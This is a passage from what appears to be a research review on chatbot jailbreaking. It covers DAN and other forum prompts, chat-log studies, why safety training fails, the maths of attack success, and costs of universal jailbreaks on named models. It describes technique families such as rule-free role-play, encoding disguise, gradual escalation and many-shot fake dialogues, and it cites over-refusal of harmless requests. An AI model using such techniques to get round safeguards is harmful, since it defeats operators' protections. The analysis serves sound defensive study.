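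This is a direct prompt injection more than a jailbreak, since no safeguard exists to prevent cupcake recipes. The user is working against the bot's operator, the propagandist. Day and colleagues call the practice a form of peace building because it shows readers that an apparent crowd of angry people may be partly automated. Their evidence is thin. They illustrate the argument with one widely shared screenshot, which they say nobody has verified, and they did not interview users or count attempts. They also concede that a bot that resists the trick may pass for a person. A person might also post the recipe as a joke and be mistaken for a bot.

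### How jailbreaks spread

People who want to jailbreak a chatbot rarely need to invent a method, because others have published theirs. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets.

The researchers relied mainly on users' own labels to identify jailbreaks. They counted a prompt as a jailbreak if its author had posted it under a tag such as "Jailbreak" or in a forum devoted to the subject, which gave them 1,405 prompts. As a check, three people each sorted 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost completely. This method still missed jailbreaks that users posted as ordinary role-playing games, and it included many that may never have worked. Users often discussed whether a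 jailbreak worked in the comments below a post.

Jailbreaks made up 9.3% of the prompts Shen and colleagues collected, but that figure doesn't measure how often people use them, because the researchers chose places where people share prompts and took only jailbreaks from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit.

Shen and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn each prompt into every other. They linked prompts that were similar enough, then used an algorithm to find 131 tightly linked groups of prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten were small. On average, a small group's prompts were shared by two accounts and disappeared after 42 days, while the larger groups involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt a jailbreak when it works. This is plausible, though a catchy idea could also spread without working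 especially well.

The oldest large group grew out of a prompt called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which tells ChatGPT to play a character who has no rules. It first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. A month later people were posting variants on other forums and on Discord. New variants stopped appearing after October, perhaps because OpenAI kept blocking them. Most jailbreaks similarly started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. From September 2023, however, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks, partly because users had begun to offer prompts packaged with a model there.

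One group of jailbreaks spread much more slowly. It began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The people who wrote these prompts had asked others not to repost them in public, to avoid detection. Developers read the public forums too, so this caution was justified. The enthusiasts in the interviews accepted that publishing a method would help developers block it, and some published for that purpose.

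Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% shared only one. But 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days, sharing an average of nine jailbreaks each. The most active shared 36 over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they came out. The forums therefore resembled the group that Inie and colleagues interviewed, with a few persistent authors and many more people who took part once.

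A jailbreak can keep circulating after it stops working. 71% of the tested prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. When Shen and colleagues then changed one word in ten in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 48% to 86%. OpenAI seems to have blocked particular wordings more than the ideas behind them. The enthusiasts had similarly found that specific techniques went out of date sooner than general strategies.

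### What people type

Chat logs record what people did, including things they would not post or admit to in a survey. But users don't label their messages as jailbreaks, so researchers have to infer attempts from the text, and every method they have used makes large mistakes.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WILDCHAT*, gave the public free access to OpenAI's models through a website that required no account, and users agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses. They then ran two programs that detect toxic text, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool. At least one of them flagged 10.5% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. When the researchers read examples that only one program had flagged, most were toxic, so either program alone misses many toxic messages.

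Nearly nine in ten of the messages OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual. This would be hard to predict from incident reports, because people who use a chatbot for erotica have little reason to post a screenshot.

Toxicity is a poor sign of manipulation, though. A user who asks plainly for an explicit story isn't trying to trick the chatbot, and neither is one who swears at it for getting a date wrong. A polite request for malware that comes with a story about a computer class may contain nothing toxic.

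In the same study, Zhao and colleagues also searched the log for seven well-known jailbreaks that users had copied from the internet, and found 9,845 uses. DAN had the most users, 531, but succeeded only 16% of the time. A prompt for erotica had only 211 users, but they used it 3,903 times, or about 18 times each, with a success rate of 62%. These users kept returning to a prompt that worked rather than exploring a new technology.

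The comparison is slightly biased against DAN. A jailbreak counted as a success if either program flagged the reply as toxic, which suits a prompt for erotica much better than one that people could use for any forbidden subject. Clear instructions for tax fraud in polite English would count as a failure. The search also found only copies of seven popular jailbreak prompts, so it missed any that users had written themselves.

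Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published another million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, collected from April to August 2023 on a free website where visitors could try and compare 25 models, again without registering. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged anything the user wrote, and as a success if it had flagged anything the model wrote.

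By this rule, 15,925 conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, were attempts and 13,463 were successes. Vicuna had no safety training of its own, so most of the "successes" were probably plain requests that the model carried out. GPT-4, which did have safety training, had 368 attempts and 109 successes.

The share of attempts also differed between models, at 3% for Vicuna-13B and 23% for the larger Vicuna-33B. Users who wanted erotica may have moved to the model that wrote it best, or a few people may have sent the same prompts repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates from this count, and they suspect that scripts produced some of the site's traffic. They also found many harmful conversations that the moderation tool had missed. Their figures may therefore overstate attempts at manipulation and understate harmful content.

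*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) tried to separate disguised requests from blunt ones in both of these logs. The researchers took single-message conversations that OpenAI's tool had flagged, sent each user's message to a model with only light safety training, and kept the message if the model gave a harmful answer. They reasoned that even a lightly trained model would refuse a blunt request, so the messages it answered were probably disguised in some way.

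This left 16,854 messages. The researchers read about 200 of them, identified 35 tactics by hand, and had GPT-4 look for these and for new ones in the rest. GPT-4 listed 105,438 examples, or about six per message, and the researchers grouped them into 5,688 clusters. In some clusters, the user put a content warning before the request, made a joke of it, or blamed the model in advance for refusing.

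The variety is impressive, but the figure of 5,688 is approximate. It depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same tactic, and a model told to look for tactics is likely to find many. Some of the messages may have been blunt requests that the lightly trained model failed to recognise. The method also leaves out every jailbreak that a user built up over several messages, although gradual escalation was one of the enthusiasts' standard techniques.

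### Are jailbreaks complicated?

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, found that jailbreaks look hardly more elaborate than ordinary chat, which is surprising if people use six tactics in a message. They combined six collections with a total of 2.2 million conversations. About nine-tenths of the conversations came from the two large logs, and the rest included two sets from the hacker conference DEF CON.

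They, too, labelled conversations by toxicity. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's messages scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a successful attempt if the model's replies did too. They labelled all other conversations as normal. On a smaller sample of 103,981 conversations, they compared the groups on 12 measures, such as the length of users' messages, the variety of their vocabulary, and how much a compression program could shrink them.

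To express the differences they used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X and Y are the values for two random messages, one from each group. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. If ties are rare, the jailbreak message was longer in about 60 of every 100 pairs. The average delta across all 36 comparisons was only 0.016.

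Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to that of normal chat, and that attackers and developers are not in an endless arms race. Their labels can't support so strong a conclusion. A short obscene request counts as a jailbreak, but an elaborate, polite deception counts as normal conversation. These mistakes make jailbreaks and normal conversations look more alike than they are.

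By contrast, the forum prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, which their writers had labelled as jailbreaks, averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of the ordinary prompts. Both findings can be true if most toxic messages in the logs are simple requests and only a few are long prompts from a forum. A user also doesn't need to be sophisticated to paste a long, complicated prompt.

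A more convincing finding is that users' messages in the WildChat log stayed about as toxic from month to month, while the models' replies became clearly less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo et al. and Zhao et al. both attribute this drop to an update by OpenAI. The log ends in spring 2024, so it can't show whether users have changed their approach since then.

### What developers report

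Developers have far larger logs than any researcher, but most of what they publish is about the accounts they close. Anthropic reports closing 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 update), 1.45 million in the second half of that year (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million from January to June 2026 (July 2026 update).

The published totals don't show how much of the almost eightfold increase in banned accounts over six months came from more people jailbreaking Claude. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service and for use in countries where it does not offer Claude. The total would also rise if Claude had more users or if detection improved, and one person can lose many accounts.

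It is also hard to tell how many of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2025, users filed about 35,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed its decision in about 1,000 of them (3%). But the owners of most of the 690,000 closed accounts did not appeal. Some knew they had broken the rules, and others may have just opened a new account.

Anthropic also publishes case studies of serious misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) covers cases between December 2025 and August 2026. For each case, Anthropic tries to estimate how much Claude added to the speed, scale and depth of what the group did. In cyberattacks, the company considers faster work at every stage a greater danger than the discovery of new software flaws. The cases show that determined groups do misuse a public model, but not how many such groups there are, because Anthropic can only describe the ones it caught.

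People can misuse a chatbot without manipulating it. Day and colleagues recount that in 2024 OpenAI reported five operations that had used its models to influence public opinion, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. Writing a short political comment in good English is an ordinary task, so a propagandist can request it a thousand times without being refused.

### Many people, few messages

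The main figures are easier to compare side by side.

| What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People who had ever tried to get output that a chatbot had refused (Grosse and Ebert) | 906 weekly users in the UK | 25.5% |
| Messages from users that at least one toxicity program flagged (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.6 million | 10.5% |
| Prompts whose authors had labelled them as jailbreaks (Shen and colleagues) | 15,140 shared prompts | 9.3% |
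| Conversations with any flagged message (Zheng and colleagues) | 1 million | 5.4% |
| Conversations with toxic messages from the user (Creo and colleagues) | 2.2 million | 5.0% |
| Uses of seven copied jailbreaks (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.6 million messages | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that each use was one message. It is the only figure from the logs limited to deliberate jailbreaks, but it covers far too few of them, so the true share on that website was probably higher.

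None of the log figures should be applied to chatbots in general, because the type of website seems to matter at least as much as the chatbot. Free websites that don't require an account attract people who don't want their name next to a request. OpenAI's tool flagged 6% of users' messages in WildChat, but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people chose to share. In the public trial of BlenderBot 3, where Meta was openly looking for weaknesses, more than a quarter of the conversations counted as adversarial.

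The survey's quarter of users and the small shares in the logs can both be right, because a person who tried once counts fully in the survey but adds very little to a log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion weekly users who each send 20 messages a week, for a total of 20 billion. If 1% of them try to get round a refusal in a given week, using three messages each, those 10 million people send 30 million such messages, or 0.15% of the traffic.

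The share of users who have ever tried grows much larger than 1% over time. If a new random 1% tried each week, the share after n weeks would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 25% in week 29. It would stay at 1% if the same 10 million people tried every week. Real users are a mixture of the two: about half of those in the British survey who had tried had done so only once, while the users of the erotica prompt in WildChat returned repeatedly. The share would therefore take longer than 29 weeks to reach a quarter, but it could reach that level even if attempts were a small part of the traffic.

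If users seek something seriously dangerous in one attempt in a thousand, that is 30,000 messages a week from 10,000 people, or 0.00015% of all messages. A classifier that caught every one of these messages and wrongly flagged only one harmless message in 10,000 would still raise about two million false alarms a week, or 67 for each dangerous message.

Most of the other attempts in the example would come from people who are curious, bored or annoyed by a needless refusal. Grosse and Ebert suggest that developers don't need to defend strictly against all of these attempts and could offer an experimental mode with looser limits for some purposes. Many users might then not need a trick, and the dangerous attempts would be mixed in with fewer harmless ones. The mode would not discourage the 10,000, because they want what it would still have to refuse.

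## Why manipulation works: the theory

Most of the techniques that enthusiasts and forum users share are ordinary writing, such as a story, an excuse or a request in an unusual form. They can work because of how a language model receives its instructions and how developers train it to refuse.

### One stream of text

When a customer writes to a bank's assistant, the operator's software joins the system prompt, which contains the bank's rules, with the conversation so far and the new message into a single sequence of tokens. The model predicts a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the reply is complete. This procedure treats the bank's rules and the customer's words the same way.

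Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the database may run commands the visitor typed. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database can never execute the text. David C points out that a language model has no such separation to enforce, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should aim to make it rarer and less damaging.

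Markers in the sequence show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but the model has to learn what they mean from training, and it learns this imperfectly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its markers to judge who is speaking.

### Training an order of priority

Developers therefore try to train models to put the operator first. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. They proposed ranking the system prompt first, the user second, and material from tools such as web search last.

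A model can't ignore everyone below the operator, because following users' instructions is its job. A car dealer's bot should obey a customer who asks for answers in Spanish, but not one who demands a car for a dollar. For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request into pieces, placed them at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one.

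After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also refused some harmless requests. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data also teach models to obey the system prompt, because the model in a typical chat log does so.

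Later versions have more levels. OpenAI has since separated its own instructions from those of the companies that build on its models, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which gives ten pairs that can conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, express the principle as a rule. Start with the set B₀ of all possible replies and go down the levels. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, then:

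Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose a shop tells its bot never to offer discounts. A customer who asks for a reply in Welsh narrows the acceptable replies to Welsh ones without discounts. If the customer then demands half price, no reply can satisfy both that demand and the shop's instruction, so the bot should drop the demand. This rule is exact, but the model still has to work out from the text what each instruction requires and who gave it. A customer who poses as the manager is trying to mislead the model about who gave the instruction.

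Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept inventing attacks on it. The tasks were simple enough for a short program to grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. Across 16 tests, the model handled an average of 94.1% of conflicting instructions correctly, up from 84.1% before the training. When the system prompt contained safety rules, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. A measure of how much users liked the model's replies fell slightly. The training included tasks in which refusal counted as a mistake, and a version trained without them refused many more harmless requests.

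A ranking of instructions helps only when two instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks often don't conflict with the system prompt, which may say only that the model is a helpful assistant. In that case, the attacker is trying to get past refusals that the model learned in training.

### Two ways that safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why those refusals fail. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues proposed that this training leaves the model with two kinds of weakness.

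They call the first "competing objectives". The same model has learned to continue text plausibly, do as the user asks and avoid harm. A user can write a prompt in which refusing would go strongly against the first two. In its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm.

The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from far more varied text than developers use to teach it refusals, so it can understand some requests that look nothing like those it learned to refuse.

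To test these ideas, the researchers took 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. One attack dictated how the reply had to begin. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when the opening implied consent, compared with 6% when it was a plain greeting. This supports the theory, because a refusal straight after an enthusiastic yes would be rare in the text the model had learned from. But the difference is only seven requests against two, and Claude answered none in either version.

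To test the other cause, Wei and colleagues put the requests into an encoding that computers use to send files as text. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mainly because it couldn't read them. Because GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack, Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve the problem on their own.

The strongest combination of techniques succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, while the simple attacks it included each succeeded on about a third or less when used alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model can resist several techniques separately and still fail when they are combined, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

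Wei and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. They couldn't inspect the developers' training data, so they had to assume that it contained few encoded requests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as poorly understood. The two causes are so broad that almost any successful jailbreak fits one of them afterwards. The comparisons between an attack and its altered version are therefore better evidence for the hypothesis than sorting jailbreaks by cause.

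The models in that study are long out of date. Newer ones refuse blunt requests more reliably but can still be jailbroken, as Mia and colleagues found. OpenAI describes its order of priority as a target. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company concedes that no training can cover every situation and that a model may generalise in unintended ways, which is close to the second cause.

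### What the main techniques exploit

Role-play mostly exploits competing objectives. Developers train models to accept requests to play a character, which are harmless in themselves. But if the character has no rules, a refusal breaks both the instruction and the style of the story. Developers can train models against particular characters, but other techniques can still work. In the 2023 tests, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful role-play request, and even a harmless one in the same form, but at least one other technique worked for each of the 32 requests.

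Persuasion gives the model a reason to help, such as needing the answer for research. This also puts helpfulness in conflict with safety, but here the reason may be true. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same sentence, and the model usually cannot tell them apart. Training it to distrust such reasons would make it less useful to the toxicologist.

Disguise relies on mismatched generalisation. The user translates the request, replaces or splits the words that would give it away, or presents it as code to finish. This works only if the model understands the disguised request but its safety training, or an external filter, doesn't catch it. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect.

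Gradual escalation seems to work for both reasons. Each new request looks like a small extension of what the model has already done. A model trained to refuse single, blunt requests may also be less likely to refuse when the same aim is spread across ten messages. That would help explain why OpenAI has found its safeguards less reliable in long conversations.

A user can also fill the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions. The most likely continuation of such a text is another answer, so the model's initial training to continue patterns conflicts with its safety training. The prompt's length helps the attack work, and a theorem published in 2023 offers an explanation.

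### Can training remove a behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that training which makes a behaviour rare, but not impossible, leaves it open to a long enough prompt. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and the good source, and α is the bad source's share before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. A prompt s then changes the balance in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two explanations:

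odds of the bad source after s = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If α is one in a million and each sentence the user writes is 20 times as likely to come from the bad source, five sentences multiply the odds by 20⁵, or 3.2 million. The odds are then about three to one in favour of the bad source, so the model's next sentence will probably come from it.

The general result gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough:

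length = (1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

β measures how much each sentence favours the bad source on average (about 3 in the example, since ln 20 ≈ 3). Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and ε is how close the model's average score must come to the limit they set for the bad source. The important feature is the logarithm. In experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, they estimated β at between 5 and 20, and ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives two to seven sentences. Training that made the behaviour a million times rarer would add at most three more if β stayed the same. They suspect that safety training may even raise β, because it makes bad text stand out more sharply from the rest, but they leave this as a conjecture.

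If a system prompt asks for good behaviour, the attack has to be longer, and the extra length is proportional to the length of the prompt. A refusal during the conversation has the same effect as another sentence from the good source, so the user has to outweigh it too. Replies from the bad source would have the opposite effect, which is consistent with the experience that a chatbot can refuse at first and then gradually give in.

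Wolf and colleagues summarise the theorem as applying to any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but the proof also requires that the bad source stay bad whatever the prompt, and that its text remain distinguishable from the good source's as the prompt grows. Nobody can extract these two sources from a real model, so the researchers tested the theory with a stand-in: a copy of the chat model Llama 2 that they had trained to behave badly. Prompts written by the copy changed the original's behaviour after about three sentences, and a standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

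Those tests covered only disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. The theorem concerns the character of the next sentence, not the accuracy of a long set of instructions. A user who can get a rude reply from a model can't necessarily get a working recipe for a weapon, which requires information the model may not have.

The proof also assumes that the model has to answer. One of its extensions covers an operator who generates several replies and always sends the best one. The required prompt length then grows only with the logarithm of the number of replies. But an outside filter can block the prompt or withhold every reply, so the theorem doesn't show that a complete product must fail.

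*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that a filter shares the model's weakness if it has also learned to tell commands from other text and reads the same stream. Some text will fool it with non-zero probability. This is probably right, but a non-zero probability can be tiny. If a model fails once in a hundred attempts, and its filter misses one in a hundred of those failures, the product fails once in 10,000 attempts. A disguised command that fools both would raise that rate. Fixed limits outside the model avoid this problem for the actions they cover. For example, if a dealer's ordering software rejects any price below a set minimum, it will reject a one-dollar sale even if a user persuades the chatbot to agree to it.

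### When many people try

A failure rate of one in 10,000 sounds low, but a popular chatbot receives a great many attempts. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

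1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.0001 this gives:

| Attempts | Probability of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically certain | 100 |

A safeguard that cuts the success rate of manipulation attempts tenfold lets an operator withstand about ten times as many attempts at the same risk. But if the rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, a service that receives a million attempts would still see ten successes on average.

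Guo and colleagues' work allows a rough check. They paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, the version of it with extra training, and that same trained version with a monitor that checked its replies. The attackers refined their attempts as they went. Those who succeeded against the same target shared a bounty, usually $510, so they had a reason to keep their methods secret.

| Target | Attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks broken, by the formula | Tasks broken, observed |
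|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 1.5% | 39% | 36.2% |
| With extra training | 52.4 | 0.4% | 19% | 11.7% |
| With extra training and monitor | 43.1 | 0.2% | 8% | 7.1% |

The formula's prediction is too high each time, most clearly in the second row, where rounding in the published rates doesn't explain the gap. This is probably because p varied from task to task. If an eighth of the tasks had a success rate of 3.2% per attempt and the rest had a rate of zero, the average would still be 0.4%, but 52 attempts per task would break only about 10% of all tasks. More attempts don't help an attacker who has no chance at a particular task. Automated experiments, which the next section covers, can repeat attempts far more often.

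On public chatbots, attempts depend on each other in several ways, most obviously because people copy prompts. If a thousand users paste the same jailbreak and the model refuses it every time, they have in effect made one attempt, so the formula overstates the chance of a first success. But once somebody finds a prompt that works, p for everyone who copies it rises from one in 10,000 to perhaps one in two, and the formula badly understates the number of successes. After that, the operator needs to find and block the prompt quickly.

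Users also learn from refusals. Suppose someone's first attempt has a probability of success of p = 0.0001, and each try raises p by 1% of its current value. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 17%, compared with 3% for someone who learns nothing. These rates are invented, but even slow learning matters when attempts take little effort.

Account bans work against the attacker, because most attackers fail many times first and David C notes that operators can log those failures. If each failed attempt carries a probability d of losing the account, the chance of succeeding before the ban is:

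p / (p + d − p·d)

With p = 0.0001 and d = 0.01, this is about 1%, no matter how many times the user tries. But a user who opens 100 accounts, one after another, has a 63% chance. A ban is therefore much more effective on a service that ties accounts to real people than on one that requires only an email address.

A restricted service also faces fewer manipulation attempts, which can make up for weaker filters, but only up to a point. Suppose a clinic's chatbot serves 500 patients, and five of them try to manipulate it three times each. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.0001 of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.15%. If the clinic's weaker filters raise p to 1%, that chance rises to 14%, the same as for an open service with the lower p after about 1,500 attempts.

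That calculation assumes the patients start without a known jailbreak. If the clinic uses the same underlying model as an open platform, millions of other people may already have searched for one. If one patient finds a published prompt that works 30% of the time on the clinic's version, three tries give a 66% chance of at least one success. The clinic's login keeps strangers from testing prompts against its filters and instructions, but they can still test them against the same model on the open platform.

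## Automated experiments on how easily chatbots are jailbroken

How exposed a chatbot is depends heavily on the probability that one attempt succeeds. Researchers can't derive this probability from theory, so they estimate it with programs that send a model thousands of attacks and count how many work. The results differ enormously between models and also depend on what the researchers count as a success.

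### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, published its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. To build it, Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can be used on their own to make a harmful request, for example by presenting it as a missing passage in a technical document. The others support an attack by adding a persona or a false authority, disguising the text, or sending a fixed follow-up message. The researchers rewrote most of the techniques because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts.

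The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, of which the team tested 1,500. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one person with long experience attacking models assembled the other 500.

Each attack was meant to get answers to harmful requests. There were 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. When the researchers made each request plainly ten times, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

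Running every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so the team searched in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried those on 24 new requests and kept the ones that worked on at least half. Finally, it ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted any that worked on at least 75% as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage discards few good attacks, because one that works on 80% of requests has a 99% chance of passing it.

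The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert-built attacks | Average spending per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

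Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited existing weak points more than found new ones. In biology, the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

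The $58 is simply what the team spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5, about $3,700, divided by the 63 it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to be sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate:

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × N/W × R

c is the price of one attempt. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and, for the share s that passes, continues to a total of 103. N/W is the average number of candidates the attacker must try to confirm one that is universal. R is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and higher if many are near-copies, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the first check, one candidate in 50 is universal, and R is 3. The attacker then needs an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate and 875 in all, which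 costs $17.50, or $52.50 after multiplying by R.

A universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 by this stricter method, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rank in the same order as they do by the simple method, but the domains don't. For Grok 4.5, cyberattacks are the cheapest of the four domains by the simple method, at $24, and the most expensive by the stricter one. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

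Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), contradicts the full report by claiming that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain. Filters probably explain much of the difference between domains. All four developers' systems blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model wrote anything, but xAI's and Google's blocked none of the plain cyber requests at that stage. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's system blocked almost no chemistry requests at that stage, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted the attacks.

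Scoring errors may also have hidden some jailbreaks. Three automated judges scored each answer for how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Team members checked 600 answers by hand and found that the judges had counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the judges missed that share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology they missed a third of successes, so at a uniform miss rate even an attack that always worked would score below 75%. The miss rate must vary between attacks, since ten did reach 75% in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, finding no jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence that none exist than the same result in the cyber domain, where the judges missed only 11% of successes.

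The leaderboard doesn't show how often strong safeguards refuse ordinary users' harmless requests. Anthropic's filters blocked all the plain harmful requests, but the team did not try harmless requests that resemble them. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested over 120 models with their providers' filters on and found that stricter models generally refused more harmless requests. A model could score 99.3 for safety and still refuse one in three harmless requests.

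### What "none found" means

The $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a minimum, and the actual price of breaking them could be higher. If one random attack in 333 were universal, a search of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time, so finding none suggests, with 95% confidence, that universal jailbreaks are rarer than that among attacks of this kind. Timm and colleagues convert such a limit into dollars, so a longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure for the same model. The figure reflects the search more than the model, since they give the same minimum for Grok 4.5 in biology.

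The true cost could be much higher, because these techniques may include no universal jailbreak for these two models. It could also be much lower for someone using other techniques. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which they consider particularly effective against the best-defended models but too expensive to run at this scale.

The count also excludes narrower jailbreaks, such as an attack that works on 70% of a domain's requests or one that works perfectly on a single dangerous request. The method that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June was narrow, by Anthropic's account. According to F5 Labs, the research group of a security company, the government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of Anthropic's tests. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks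 later and would probably have recorded a count of zero even if the method had still worked.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with more time to attack, found universal jailbreaks in all the leading models it tested. But the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. Models' general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance. Davies credits the gains to developers' work on safeguards. This fits the FAR.AI results, in which models of the same generation had very different defences.

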